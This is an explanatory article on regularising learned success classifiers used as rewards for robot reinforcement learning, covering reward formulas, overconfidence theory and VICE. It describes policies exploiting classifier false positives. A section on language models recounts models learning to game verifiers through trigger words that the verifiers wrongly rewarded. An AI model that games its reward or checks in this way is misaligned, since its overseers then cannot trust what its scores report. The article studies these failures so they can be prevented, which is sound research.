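# Regularising learned reward classifiers in robotic reinforcement learning

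## How a success classifier supplies a robot's reward

Reinforcement learning trains a robot by trial and error. The robot attempts a task many times and receives a numerical reward for what happens, and a learning algorithm adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. When the robot works from camera images, the reward can come from a success classifier, a neural network that takes in an image and outputs the probability that it shows the completed task. People train this classifier on a limited set of examples, so it makes mistakes, and a robot that learns to increase its reward tends to end up in situations where the classifier is wrong. Regularisation is the set of techniques that keep the classifier from fitting its examples too closely.

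In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) had a robot arm learn to push a mug onto a coaster. The arm's only input was a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, so it had no direct measurement of its joint angles or the mug's position. An attempt counted as a success if the mug ended up completely within the coaster.

### Policy, reward and return

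At each time step the arm receives one image (the state, or observation) and moves its gripper (the action). The policy is the learned rule that turns the image into the movement, in this case a convolutional neural network. The mug starts in a different place in each attempt (an episode), so a memorised movement would not work.

The reward is a single number for each step. What the policy learns to maximise is the return, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later ones counting for less:

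return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is a little below 1. Singh and colleagues used 0.99, at which a reward of 1 that arrives a hundred steps from now adds about 0.37 to the present return. Because the return includes future rewards, a good policy can go through several low-reward steps while the gripper moves behind the mug, if the push that follows brings enough reward.

Robot time is limited, so learning algorithms for real robots reuse past experience, which they store in a replay buffer. Each stored step records an image, the action taken and the image that followed. The algorithm uses random batches of these steps to train a critic, a network that predicts the return to expect after a given action in a given state. It then shifts the policy towards actions with higher predicted returns. The mug task took about 6,200 time steps this way, or about 90 minutes of real time.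 The arm learns what counts as success only through the reward, so an error in the reward changes the task it learns.

### Why people supply examples instead of a formula

To write the mug reward by hand, a programmer would need code that finds the mug and the coaster among the 21,168 numbers in each image (84 × 84 pixels in three colours) and measures the gap between them. That code would be a perception system, which learning directly from pixels was meant to avoid. Earlier projects often added sensors instead, such as thermal cameras to track a poured liquid or accelerometers on a door, but each new task needed new equipment.

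Some tasks do allow a hand-written reward. In *SERL*, a software package for reinforcement learning on real robots, Luo, Hu and colleagues (2024) could write one for inserting a circuit board because the gripper holds the part rigidly, so the gripper's position determines the part's. This approach fails when the object can move independently of the gripper. When Singh and colleagues rewarded an arm for bringing its gripper close to a target point in a cloth-draping task, the gripper moved there in a straight line and did not drape the cloth over the box.

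Most people can tell at a glance whether a mug is on a coaster, and can photograph it there. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) distinguished showing a robot how to do a task, which takes a full demonstration, from showing it what the outcome should look like, which takes only goal examples. Singh and colleagues supplied 80 goal images for the mug task. A set of goal examples can also express a condition that no single image captures. In another of their tasks, the arm had to put a book into any empty slot on a shelf, and the examples showed books in more than one slot.

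A classifier also needs failures to compare the successes with. The user can supply these too, but Singh (2019), in *End-to-end deep reinforcement learning without reward engineering*, notes that the failures would have to cover every part of the space the robot might visit. (The method of Fu and colleagues, VICE, takes its negatives from the robot's own attempts.)

### The basic procedure

In the simplest procedure, a person collects labelled images, trains the classifier on them, freezes it, and then runs reinforcement learning with the classifier's output as the reward.

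Collecting the images can be quick. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) describe HIL-SERL, a system for which an operator steers the robot by remote control and gathers about 200 positive and 1,000 negative images in around five minutes. Johannsmeier and Narang (2026), in *PAKT*, use the same method with more data, roughly 1,500 positives and 3,000 negatives per task. The operator holds down a button while the robot is in a successful state, and every other frame becomes a negative. *WoVR+* (2026) labels whole recordings. Every frame from the first marked success onwards is a positive, while the earlier frames, and all frames of failed attempts, are negatives.

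For each image, the network computes a number z, called the logit, which can take any value. The sigmoid function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), converts the logit into a probability p between 0 and 1. Inverting this function gives z = log(p/(1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds of success. A logit of 0 gives p = 0.5, 4.6 gives p = 0.99, and 9.2 gives p = 0.9999, so when p is close to 0 or 1, a large change in the logit barely changes the probability.

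Training adjusts the network to minimise the cross-entropy between its probabilities and the labels. With y = 1 for a success and y = 0 for a failure, the loss for one image is

−[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

using natural logarithms, as in all the figures below. A success scored at 0.99 costs 0.01; the same success scored at 0.5 costs 0.69, and at 0.01 it costs 4.6. The loss keeps falling as p approaches the correct label and never quite reaches zero. If the network can separate its training examples cleanly, further training therefore goes on pushing the logits outwards, towards ever greater confidence.

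A false positive occurs when the finished classifier scores a failure as a success, for instance when a mug stands just beside the coaster. This rewards the robot for not doing the task. A false negative occurs when the classifier scores a real success as a failure, which slows learning by withholding a reward the robot should have received. Accuracy, the usual summary figure, does not distinguish between the two errors. Luo and colleagues report that the HIL-SERL classifiers generally exceed 95% accuracy on evaluation images, but on a set with five failures for every success, a classifier that labelled every image a failure would score 83%. The team also collects extra images where it notices false positives or false negatives.

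Once the classifier is frozen, reinforcement learning uses its output to compute the reward. Singh and colleagues ran this procedure as a baseline on three real tasks, including the mug task, and it failed all ten trials on each. HIL-SERL, which also keeps its classifiers fixed, reached 100% success on tasks such as seating a memory card in a motherboard. The two projects differ in their training images, in how they turn probabilities into rewards and in how much a human helps the robot, so comparing them does not show which of these differences caused the gap in results.

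### Turning a probability into a reward

The simplest method gives a reward of 1 when the classifier's output is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, so extra confidence above the threshold doesn't increase the reward. HIL-SERL uses this binary reward, as does *VE2VF* (2026), a method for training robots on tasks that involve contact. Johannsmeier and Narang set the threshold at p > 0.85, which accepts fewer false positives than a threshold of 0.5 but rejects more true successes. Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation* describes the same steps for a current reward model, in which the network outputs a logit for each frame, a sigmoid converts it to a probability, and the probability is compared with a threshold.

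The other common rewards keep the whole range of the classifier's output, and three formulas recur.

| Reward | p = 0.01 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.99 | Lower limit | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| log p | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.01 | none | 0 |
| log p − log(1 − p) | −4.60 | 0 | 4.60 | none | none |
| −log(1 − p) | 0.01 | 0.69 | 4.61 | 0 | none |

The middle formula is the logit, which is the sum of the other two. Only log p has an upper limit. If the classifier's output for an image rises from 0.99 to 0.9999, log p increases by about 0.01, while the logit and −log(1 − p) each increase by about 4.6. For −log(1 − p), this gain is about as large as the gain from 0.01 to 0.99, although an image scored at 0.9999 may show a mug no better placed than one scored at 0.99. At low probabilities, log p and the logit still separate a hopeless state (0.0001) from a merely bad one (0.01) by about 4.6, while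 −log(1 − p) differs by only about 0.01.

Fu and colleagues derived log p by treating the reward as the log-probability that an event, here success, occurs. Since no probability exceeds 1, this reward never exceeds 0. Singh and colleagues used the same form, and the SERL package offers it. Sharma, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) trained an arm to practise tasks such as hanging a cloth on a hook. Their paper, *Self-Improving Robots*, gives the logit as the reward in a simplified version of VICE, but they chose −log(1 − p) for the arm.

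The sign of the reward also matters when the robot's behaviour can end an episode early. Suppose an episode stops once the mug is on the coaster, and the classifier gives 0.5 to a mug resting against the coaster's edge. With a reward of −log(1 − p), fifty steps at the edge give a discounted return of about 27 and finishing at once gives 4.6, so the robot does better by staying at the edge. With a reward of log p, the returns are about −27 and −0.01, so it does better by finishing at once.

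Research on this effect comes mostly from adversarial imitation learning, in which a classifier (there called a discriminator) learns to tell an expert's behaviour from the robot's, and its output serves as the reward. In *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) give a three-state example in which a policy that doubles back once before reaching the goal earns more under −log(1 − p) than the expert who goes straight to it. An always-negative reward has the opposite bias, towards ending episodes early. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) considers this bias potentially helpful where the fastest way to complete a task is preferred, as it is in the mug example.

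Researchers disagree about whether the logit, which can be positive or negative, biases the robot towards longer or shorter episodes. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) argues that it favours neither. Kostrikov and colleagues are less sure, because early in training the discriminator easily recognises the robot's clumsy attempts, so nearly all the rewards are negative and the robot learns to cut its episodes short. They propose learning a reward for the state after the episode ends, instead of leaving it at zero. The largest comparison, *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* by Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), supports the concern about sign. In simulated tasks where a fall or a dropped object ends the episode, −log(1 − p) did much better than the other formulas, but the advantage disappeared once the researchers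 modelled the end state explicitly. Much of the apparent imitation had come from a reward for staying upright. These were walking and hand-manipulation tasks with expert demonstrations, so the ranking of the formulas may not carry over to success classifiers, though the effect of the reward's sign on episode length does.

### Overfitting, regularisation and shaping

A classifier overfits when it fits its training examples by relying on details that do not hold for new images. If the arm was on the left in all 80 mug photographs and on the right in most of the failures, the network could sort the training images by the arm's position alone. It would score well on those images but misclassify a new one in which the arm was on the left and the mug was somewhere else.

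Regularisation is any constraint on the classifier, or change to its training, that discourages this kind of fit. A mild example is randomly cropping and shifting the training images, as Sharma and colleagues do, so that the network cannot rely on exact pixel positions. Stronger forms blend examples together or limit how fast the output can change with the input.

Reward shaping means giving a reward that rises as the robot nears success, so that the robot can tell a better failed attempt from a worse one. If p were 0.01 with the mug far from the coaster, 0.2 close by and 0.99 on top of it, log p would rise from −4.6 to −1.6 to almost zero, and the arm would earn more reward as it brought the mug closer. Fu and colleagues credit this kind of shaping for their learned rewards working much better than a reward given only on success.

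A classifier's reward does not necessarily rise gradually as the robot gets closer to success. Singh and colleagues point out that a neural network's output can jump after a tiny change in the image, and Sharma and colleagues add that a classifier that separates goal images from the robot's attempts too well gives hardly any signal in between. Designers therefore have a reason to regularise apart from reducing false positives, because a smoother classifier is easier to learn from. HIL-SERL does not use reward shaping, since Luo and colleagues found it slow to design and specific to each task. Under its 0-or-1 reward, a near miss gets the same reward as no attempt at all, so the robot depends on 20 to 30 human demonstrations, and usually on an operator's corrections during training, to reach its first successes.

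## Why reinforcement learning finds a classifier's mistakes

Around 2018, researchers who used a success classifier as a robot's reward commonly trained it once and left it unchanged while the robot learned. *A Practical Approach to Insertion with Variable Socket Position* (Vecerik, Sushkov and colleagues, 2018) used a frozen classifier to teach an arm to push a round peg into a hole with 0.5 mm of clearance, and to press a flexible two-pronged clip into its housing. The socket moved by 2 to 4 cm between attempts. A camera in the robot's hand recorded the classifier's training images during a few minutes of remote control. Freezing the classifier saved computing time, because the network processed each image only once, before the reward went into the replay buffer.

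The team tried to prevent overfitting by varying the brightness and colour of the training images, penalising large weights, and replacing the labels 1 and 0 with 0.999 and 0.001. The arm received a reward only when the classifier's output exceeded 0.88. Even so, policies occasionally learned to collect reward from false positives. Vecerik and colleagues suspected this was because the policy's input included eight numbers computed inside the classifier, which gave it detailed information about what drove the classifier's output. They therefore trained a second classifier, withheld its internal values from the policy, and gave a reward only when both outputs exceeded 0.88. They report that this stopped the exploitation, but give no count of how often it had happened. The finished policies succeeded in 97% of attempts with the peg and 77% with the clip.

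In *Few-Shot Goal Inference for Visuomotor Learning and Planning*, Xie, Singh and colleagues (2018) adapted a classifier to each new task using only five images of success, then froze it. They had first trained the network on many other tasks to find starting weights that needed only this small adjustment to give a usable classifier (a technique called meta-learning). In one experiment, a simulated gripper had to arrange a string of beads into a given shape. Because the classifier's probabilities were not always reliable, the team gave no reward when they fell below a threshold. The resulting shapes had a median distance of 0.27 from the target, compared with 0.16 when the reward used the beads' true positions. In most of the tasks where the policy did badly, it had still raised the classifier's score, which means that the learning algorithm had worked but the classifier had rewarded the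 wrong shapes.

### What accuracy on a fixed set of images leaves out

Designers usually test a classifier on images held out from training and average its accuracy over them. This average depends on how common each kind of image is in the test set, and reinforcement learning changes how often the classifier receives each kind.

Suppose that 1,000 held-out failures include ten in which the mug leans on the coaster's rim, and that the classifier accepts those ten and correctly rejects the other 990. Its false-positive rate is 1%. If a policy now ends half of its attempts with the mug on the rim and fails in some other way in the rest, the rate becomes 50%, though the classifier is exactly the same. A simple inequality covers the general case:

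error rate under the policy ≤ C × error rate on the held-out images

Here C is the largest factor by which the policy makes any state more common than in the held-out set. In the mug example, C is 50. If the policy reaches a state that never occurred in the held-out set, C has no upper limit, and the measured accuracy gives no guarantee about the reward in that state.

The learning algorithm increases C where it does the most harm. Early in training, the arm happens to leave the mug on the rim and receives a reward. The policy shifts towards the actions that led there, so the arm leaves the mug on the rim more often and collects more rewarded steps. If the arm has not yet put the mug fully on the coaster, the policy has no better outcome to learn from.

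A false negative becomes rarer during training, because the policy gets no reward for the state and so doesn't learn to return to it. Singh and colleagues attribute exploitation to false positives rather than false negatives, since the policy learns to reach states with a high predicted probability of success. A classifier with 99% accuracy can therefore be a worse reward than one with 95%, if the remaining 1% consists of misclassified failures that the robot can easily produce.

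### Three kinds of error

A classifier can accept a failure for several reasons, and a remedy for one of them may do nothing for another.

A classifier that scores perfectly on its training examples may have memorised them. Modern image networks have enough capacity to do this easily. Lyu and Li (2019) note in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* that they can fit even randomly assigned labels, where there is no rule to learn. A perfect score on 80 mug photographs is thus weak evidence that the network responds to the mug. If it has sorted the photographs by the position of the arm, held-out photographs from the same session will probably share the pattern, so testing on them will not expose the mistake. The policy can then earn its reward by holding the arm in the right place and ignoring the mug.

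A separate problem is that a classifier can be overconfident on images unlike any in its training set, perhaps because the gripper covers most of the camera's view or the mug has fallen on its side. The training labels don't determine the correct output for such an image. A cautious classifier would return a middling probability, but an ordinary network may return 0.99.

In a plausible failure, the image is close to the training data and the classifier systematically mistakes it for success. For example, a clip with one prong in place looks much like a clip with both. Vecerik and colleagues knew of this failure and included it among the failed demonstrations they gave the policy to learn from. Another example is an attempt that performs the right action on the wrong object. To correct such errors, the classifier needs labelled near misses or a camera view that shows the difference. More photographs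 of ordinary successes would not help, and neither would lower confidence on unfamiliar images.

More than one of these causes can affect the same image. Distinguishing them is still useful, because a method that reduces overconfidence may not change the score of the one-pronged clip.

### How training inflates the logits

Classifiers become overconfident partly because the cross-entropy loss never reaches zero, so pushing a logit further in the correct direction always lowers the loss a little.

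The simplest classifier multiplies each feature of the image by a weight and adds up the results to get the logit, z = w·x. Suppose the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights gives every success a positive logit and every failure a negative one. Doubling those weights doubles every logit without changing any classification, which lowers the loss on every training image. Each further doubling lowers the loss again, so no finite set of weights minimises it.

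Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* that the weights grow without limit when gradient descent, the standard step-by-step method of reducing a loss, runs on separable data without regularisation. The logit of every training example also grows without limit, in the direction of its label. The weights grow in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps, so going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles them. Their direction converges to the one whose boundary leaves the widest gap between the two classes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise describes late training as mostly an increase in scale, with a slow rotation of the boundary.

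Lyu and Li extended the result to deep networks without bias terms (the constants that a layer adds to its sums). Once such a network with L layers fits its training data, the size of its weights grows as (log t)^(1/L), where t is the number of training steps. Its logits are proportional to the L-th power of that size, so they again grow roughly as log t.

The change in scale also affects images outside the training set, including those on the wrong side of the boundary. For example, a near miss with a logit of 1.2 has a probability of 0.77, so a threshold of 0.88 rejects it. If further training doubles the scale without moving the boundary, accuracy at the usual cut-off of 0.5 stays the same, but the logit rises to 2.4 and the probability to 0.92, so the same image now earns a reward.

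An experiment by Soudry and colleagues shows that this growth can go unnoticed when only accuracy is measured. They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the training set, the error rate on held-out images fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, but the loss on those images rose from 0.52 to 1.18. The network made fewer mistakes but became much more confident in those that remained. This is often an improvement for ordinary classification, but it may make a reward worse, especially under formulas such as the logit, which keep rising with confidence.

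These theorems describe long, unregularised training, and methods used in practice weaken the effect. A penalty on large weights gives the loss a finite minimum. The labels of 0.999 that Vecerik and colleagues used do the same, because the loss is then lowest at p = 0.999, a logit of about 6.9. (Their paper gives 3.8, which does not match the usual formula.) These measures limit the logits of the training images but do not determine the logit of an image that looks different.

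### What happens away from the training images

How a classifier responds to unfamiliar inputs depends on the network's architecture as well as the loss. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, analysed networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. Many image classifiers use ReLUs.

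Each ReLU is either on or off. As long as none of them switches, the network is a linear function of its input, so its logit is z = v·x + a for some fixed v and a. The switches divide the input space into a finite number of regions with flat sides, each with its own v and a. A straight line outwards from zero can cross only a finite number of boundaries, and after the last one it stays in a single region, where the logit changes at a constant rate along the line.

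If the logit at distance d along that line is 0.5d − 3, for instance, the probability of success is 0.5 at d = 6, 0.88 at d = 10 and 0.999 at d = 20. The sigmoid turns linear growth in the logit into near certainty, even though the network has no training data nearby. Hein and colleagues proved that in almost every direction the confidence in some class approaches 1 as d grows, under the mild condition that no two classes have exactly the same linear part in any region. For a success classifier with a single logit, this means that v must not be zero.

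The classifier may just as well become confident of failure, since a rate of −0.5 would drive the probability of success to zero. But a policy can exploit the classifier if it can reach even one direction in which the logit rises. Raising the reward threshold does not prevent this, because the probability eventually passes any threshold below 1. The effect also depends on the architecture. The same paper shows that radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near particular training points, give every class almost the same probability far from the data.

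Pixel brightness has a minimum and a maximum, however, so an image cannot move indefinitely far from the training data. Hein and colleagues state that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images, so they measured the effect experimentally. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images, 0.80 on photographs of house numbers and 0.83 on smoothed random noise, though neither the house numbers nor the noise fitted any of its ten categories. When they scaled up noise images until the classifiers were nearly certain and then clipped the pixels back into the permitted range, between 98.7% and 99.9% of the images still received more than 95% confidence, depending on the dataset.

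Another of their tests is closer to what a policy does. A network trained on handwritten digits had an average confidence of only 0.46 on noise images. The researchers then used an optimiser to alter each image, within a fixed limit per pixel, to maximise the network's confidence, and the average rose to 1.00. The optimiser had found confident errors close to almost every noise image, which random sampling alone had not revealed.

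A robot has much less freedom than that optimiser, because it can change the image only by moving its arm and the objects in front of it. A fixed camera also shows the same table each time, so the images the robot can produce resemble the training set far more than noise does. The theorem and the measurements show a tendency of this type of network, but they do not prove that robots fail in this way.

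The results also support treating overconfidence and plausible failures as separate problems. Hein and colleagues retrained the CIFAR-10 network to give low confidence on noise, including noise that an optimiser had altered. Its confidence on house numbers dropped from 0.80 to 0.26. On CIFAR-100, a set of similar small photographs in other categories, it stayed at 0.76, so the retraining did not lower confidence on unfamiliar images that resembled its training photographs.

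### The odds that a false positive is within reach

Even a classifier with few errors gives a policy many chances to find one. Suppose that the robot can reach K different failed end states, and that the classifier accepts each of them with a probability of 1%, independently of the others. The chance that it rejects all of them is 0.99^K, so the chance of at least one false positive is

1 − 0.99^K

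This probability is 10% for K = 10, 63% for K = 100 and 99% for K = 500. Reducing the false-positive rate tenfold, to 0.1%, lowers the probability for K = 500 to 39%, but it rises to 99% again with 5,000 reachable states. A robot arm with a continuous range of movements can leave a mug in far more than 500 positions.

The assumption of independence is clearly wrong, because the classifier will usually give the same verdict on two images of a mug in nearly the same place. If the 500 end states form 25 groups of 20 and each group shares one verdict, the chance of at least one false positive falls from 99% to 22%. But an error then covers all 20 states in its group, so the arm can more easily reach it by accident and return to it. The calculation also leaves out how hard a false positive is to reach and whether the policy will find a real success first.

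Independence also matters for the double check in the insertion experiments. If two classifiers each accepted 1% of failures and their errors were independent, both would accept only 0.01% of failures. With 500 end states, the chance of at least one shared false positive would be about 5%. But classifiers that learn from similar images tend to make similar mistakes, and both could easily accept a clip with one prong inserted. Similarly, in the evaluation of language models, *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies on faulty automatic rewards, cites a finding that nine leading models used as judges provided only about as much information as two independent votes.

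### Errors that a policy can repeat

All 58 studies in the synthesis concern language models learning to answer questions or write programs. A verifier, which can be an answer checker, a set of software tests or another model, decides which attempts earn a reward, as a success classifier does for a robot. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the harm from a verifier's errors depends less on how frequent they are than on whether the policy can find and reproduce them.

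Random errors show why frequency alone is a poor guide. Suppose a verifier accepts 10% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, with no pattern in either. A failure then earns 0.1 on average and a success 0.8. The gap has shrunk from 1 to 0.7, which slows learning, but succeeding is still the best way to earn reward. In general the gap is

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate

and the policy continues to learn in the right direction as long as J is above zero. In one of the experiments that the synthesis covers, a model reached 72% on a mathematics test although the rewards for 40% of the questions were reversed, compared with 76% with correct rewards. Tolerance varied widely, and another model collapsed when 30% were reversed.

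A systematic error depends on some property of the attempt, and the policy can learn to produce that property. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing a particular trigger. When the trigger was the word "python", the model ended up solving 0.6% of problems at the first try, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When the trigger was "Certainly" as the opening word, this rate levelled off at 64.3%. The model did not learn to exploit a trigger that worked only half the time. The damage depended on the extra reward from the trigger multiplied by how often the model produced the trigger before training.

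Accuracy measured before reinforcement learning predicted these outcomes only roughly. In one comparison, judges with an accuracy of 81% or less made the policy worse than it was at the start, while those at 92% or more improved it. But a reward model that had resisted deliberate attacks beforehand still failed during reinforcement learning. Gupta and Joshi also cite earlier theoretical work in which wrong rewards in just a few states cause almost the largest possible loss of performance.

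If the same pattern holds for robots, a false positive is most dangerous when the arm often reaches it by chance and gets the reward every time. A mug on the rim of the coaster would meet both conditions. A false positive that depends on one exact reflection of light probably would not, because the arm could not reproduce it reliably. This is an inference from language models, which can write any word directly. A robot has to reach a state through contact and friction, which could change the pattern.

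Even in language models, repeatable errors do not always lead to exploitation. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small models to write programs, using either a weak set of tests (about three per problem) or a much stronger one (about a hundred) as the reward. The weak tests accepted the same wrong programs every time, so these errors could not average out. After 400 training steps, the models trained with the weak tests were only 0.2 percentage points behind on new problems, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. The share of reward that went to wrong programs did not grow during training, and the untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs. Zhang interprets this as training selecting errors the models already made, with no sign that they learned to seek out new ones, and limits the claim to models of this size and to short training.

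Those false positives were specific to individual problems. An incorrect program that passed the tests for one problem received no reward on the next, and the models trained on 250 problems. A robot that trains on a single task faces the same classifier in every episode, so one reachable false positive can keep producing reward throughout training.

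## Training the classifier against the robot's own attempts, 2018 to 2019

VICE, introduced by Fu and colleagues in 2018, retrains the success classifier while the policy learns instead of freezing it. The positives are still the user's goal examples, but the negatives are states the policy has visited. If the arm keeps leaving the mug on the coaster's rim, images of the mug on the rim accumulate among the negatives, and the classifier's score for them falls. Luo and colleagues, who offer VICE as a reward option in SERL, liken it to a generative adversarial network, in which one network generates images and another (the discriminator) learns to tell them from real ones. In VICE, the policy is the generator and the success classifier is the discriminator.

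### Success as an event

Fu and colleagues derive the method by treating reinforcement learning as probabilistic inference. At each time step, a variable e equals 1 if the event the user wants, such as the mug standing on the coaster, happens, and 0 otherwise. The reward is log p(e = 1 | s, a), the logarithm of the event's probability given the state s and the action a. The learning problem is then to infer which actions probably led to the event, given that it happened.

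The three types of query differ in when the event must happen. An ALL query requires it at every step, which suits a task such as balancing. An AT query requires it at one chosen step, and an ANY query at least once. If an episode has three steps with event probabilities of 0.1, 0.9 and 0.1, the probability that the event happens at all three is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.009, and the probability that it happens at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.919. The logarithm of 0.009 is the sum of the three log-probabilities, so the ALL query amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with a summed reward.

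The calculation runs backwards from the end of the episode. Let Q(s, a) be the log-probability that the query will be satisfied from this step on, and V(s) the corresponding value before the robot has chosen an action. With s′ as the next state and E as the average over possible next states,

ALL: Q(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a) + log E[exp V(s′)]

ANY: Q(s, a) = log( p(e = 1 | s, a) + p(e = 0 | s, a) × E[exp V(s′)] )

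In the ANY formula, the event either happens now or has to happen later. The policy picks each action with probability exp(Q − V), so it favours actions that make the event more likely.

Exact inference of this kind has a flaw when the outcome of an action is partly random. Given that the mug ended up on the coaster, a lucky bounce looks more likely than it really was, so the resulting policy takes too many risks. Fu and colleagues correct this by fixing the physical probabilities at their true values and letting only the policy vary. For the ALL query, the policy then maximises the expected sum of

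log p(e = 1 | s, a) − log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s. The second term rewards the policy for keeping its actions varied, which helps it to explore.

To test the queries without a learned classifier, the team wrote the event probabilities by hand for a simulated arm that throws a block at a target. The block's average distance from the target was similar under both queries (0.61 for ANY and 0.59 for ALL), but its closest approach was 0.25 under ANY and 0.36 under ALL. The ANY query does not penalise the steps before the block arrives.

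### Learning the probability from goal examples

Nobody can write down p(e = 1 | s, a) for camera images, so VICE estimates it from the user's goal examples, treating them as samples of what the robot sees when the event has happened. It fits a model that makes these examples as probable as possible. Since probabilities must add up to 1, the model can only assign more probability to the examples by assigning less elsewhere. Each training step therefore raises the probability of the examples and lowers that of samples drawn from the model itself.

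Drawing those samples directly is impractical for images. VICE takes samples from the policy instead, because a policy that maximises the learned reward goes to the states that the model currently classifies as successes. Using the policy's states as negatives therefore follows from the derivation, and it also puts the negatives where the policy would exploit the classifier.

The classifier has a special form, which comes from earlier work on inferring a reward from full demonstrations by Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*:

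D(s, a) = exp(f(s, a)) / (exp(f(s, a)) + π(a | s))

D is the probability that the state and action came from the goal examples. Only f is a trained network, since the policy supplies π(a | s). Dividing D by 1 − D leaves exp(f)/π, so

log D − log(1 − D) = f(s, a) − log π(a | s)

The policy should therefore maximise the classifier's logit, with f in place of log p(e = 1 | s, a). If exp(f) is 0.9 for some action and the policy chooses that action with probability 0.1, D is 0.9. If that probability rises to 0.9, D falls to 0.5, although f is unchanged. An ordinary discriminator outputs 0.5 everywhere once the policy matches the examples, which Fu, Luo and Levine point out makes it useless as a lasting reward. Separating out π lets f keep the information that an ordinary discriminator loses.

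Singh and colleagues state that f converges to log p(e = 1 | s, a). In the 2017 paper's narrower result, an unrestricted f converges to the advantage, which measures how good an action is compared with the best policy's usual behaviour in the same state. The proof that f recovers the reward itself, up to a constant, requires that the reward depend only on the state and that actions have no random effects. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge an approximation in VICE. The derivation draws negative states from a fixed, uniform distribution, but in practice they come from the states the policy visits, which biases them.

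In each round of VICE, the robot runs its current policy and records the states and actions. The classifier then trains to separate the goal examples from these recordings, which changes f. Finally, the policy trains on the updated reward.

### The comparison with a frozen classifier

Fu and colleagues tested VICE on three simulated tasks. In the first, a point had to find its way through a small maze, with an overhead image as the policy's input. In the second, a four-legged "ant" had to crawl to a spot 3 m away, using its joint angles and position as input. In the third, a robot arm had to push a cylinder to a target, using camera images and joint measurements. The researchers used 1,000 goal examples for the maze, 500 for the ant and 10,000 for the arm.

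The team trained the frozen classifier on the same kind of goal examples, and used an equal number of states from a randomly moving policy as negative examples. They also trained policies on the true outcome, with a reward of 1 inside the goal region and 0 outside it. The results are average final distances from the goal over five runs, so lower is better.

| Task | Query | Frozen classifier | VICE | True 0-or-1 reward |
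|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | ALL | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Maze | ANY | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
| Ant | ALL | 2.71 | 0.64 | 1.61 |
| Ant | ANY | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Pushing arm | ALL | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Pushing arm | ANY | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

VICE came closer to the goal than the frozen classifier in every row. With the frozen classifier and the ANY query, the ant finished farther from the goal than it started. The maze result is less certain, because the runs varied by about as much as the gap between the two methods.

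On the pushing task, VICE also did better than the true reward, which is zero until the cylinder first reaches the target. It roughly matched a hand-written reward based on the distances between arm, cylinder and target, which requires the cylinder's exact position. Fu and colleagues attribute VICE's performance to reward shaping. On the ant task, VICE also did better on average than the true reward, but the true-reward runs varied so much that the difference could be due to chance.

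However, the frozen classifier was a weak baseline. A randomly moving ant rarely gets near a spot 3 m away, so the classifier's training set probably contained very few near misses. A frozen classifier trained on the failures of a half-competent policy might have done much better. Final distances also cannot show whether a policy failed because it found false positives or because the classifier gave it too little guidance.

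On the real robot, Singh and colleagues used a version of VICE that takes its negatives from the replay buffer, with 80 goal images per task. It draped the cloth in all ten trials and shelved the book in 60% of trials, while the frozen classifier never shelved the book. Both failed every time at pushing the mug, a task solved only by a version that also asked a person to label some images. The original VICE would have been too slow for a real arm. Its simulated pushing run used about ten million samples (1,000 rounds with a batch of 10,000), compared with about 6,200 time steps for the mug on the real robot.

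### What an ideal classifier outputs

Including the action in the classifier is awkward because a photograph of a finished task has no action attached. Orsini and colleagues also found that the log π(a | s) term significantly hurt performance in imitation learning, mainly because it did not work well with soft actor-critic, a learning algorithm that reuses old experience. Sharma and colleagues describe a simplified VICE whose classifier takes only the state as input. One can then calculate what a perfectly trained classifier would output.

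Let p_goal(s) be the share of goal examples that show state s, and p_policy(s) the share of the policy's states that do. If training uses equal numbers of both, state s contributes

−[p_goal(s) log D(s) + p_policy(s) log(1 − D(s))]

to the cross-entropy loss. With a flexible enough network, D(s) can take its best value at each state separately. *From GAN to WGAN* (2019) works through this step by setting the derivative to zero, which gives p_goal/D = p_policy/(1 − D), and therefore

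D(s) = p_goal(s) / (p_goal(s) + p_policy(s))

This is the same result that *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) proved for image generators.

If 0.1% of the goal photographs mistakenly show the mug on the rim, p_goal for that state is 0.001. Early on, the arm leaves the mug there in only 0.01% of its states, so D is 0.001/0.0011, or 0.91. As the policy learns to exploit this reward, the reward shrinks. D falls to 0.09 when the rim makes up 1% of the arm's states, and to 0.001/0.201, or about 0.005, at 20%. A real goal state that the policy visits exactly as often as it appears among the examples gets 0.5.

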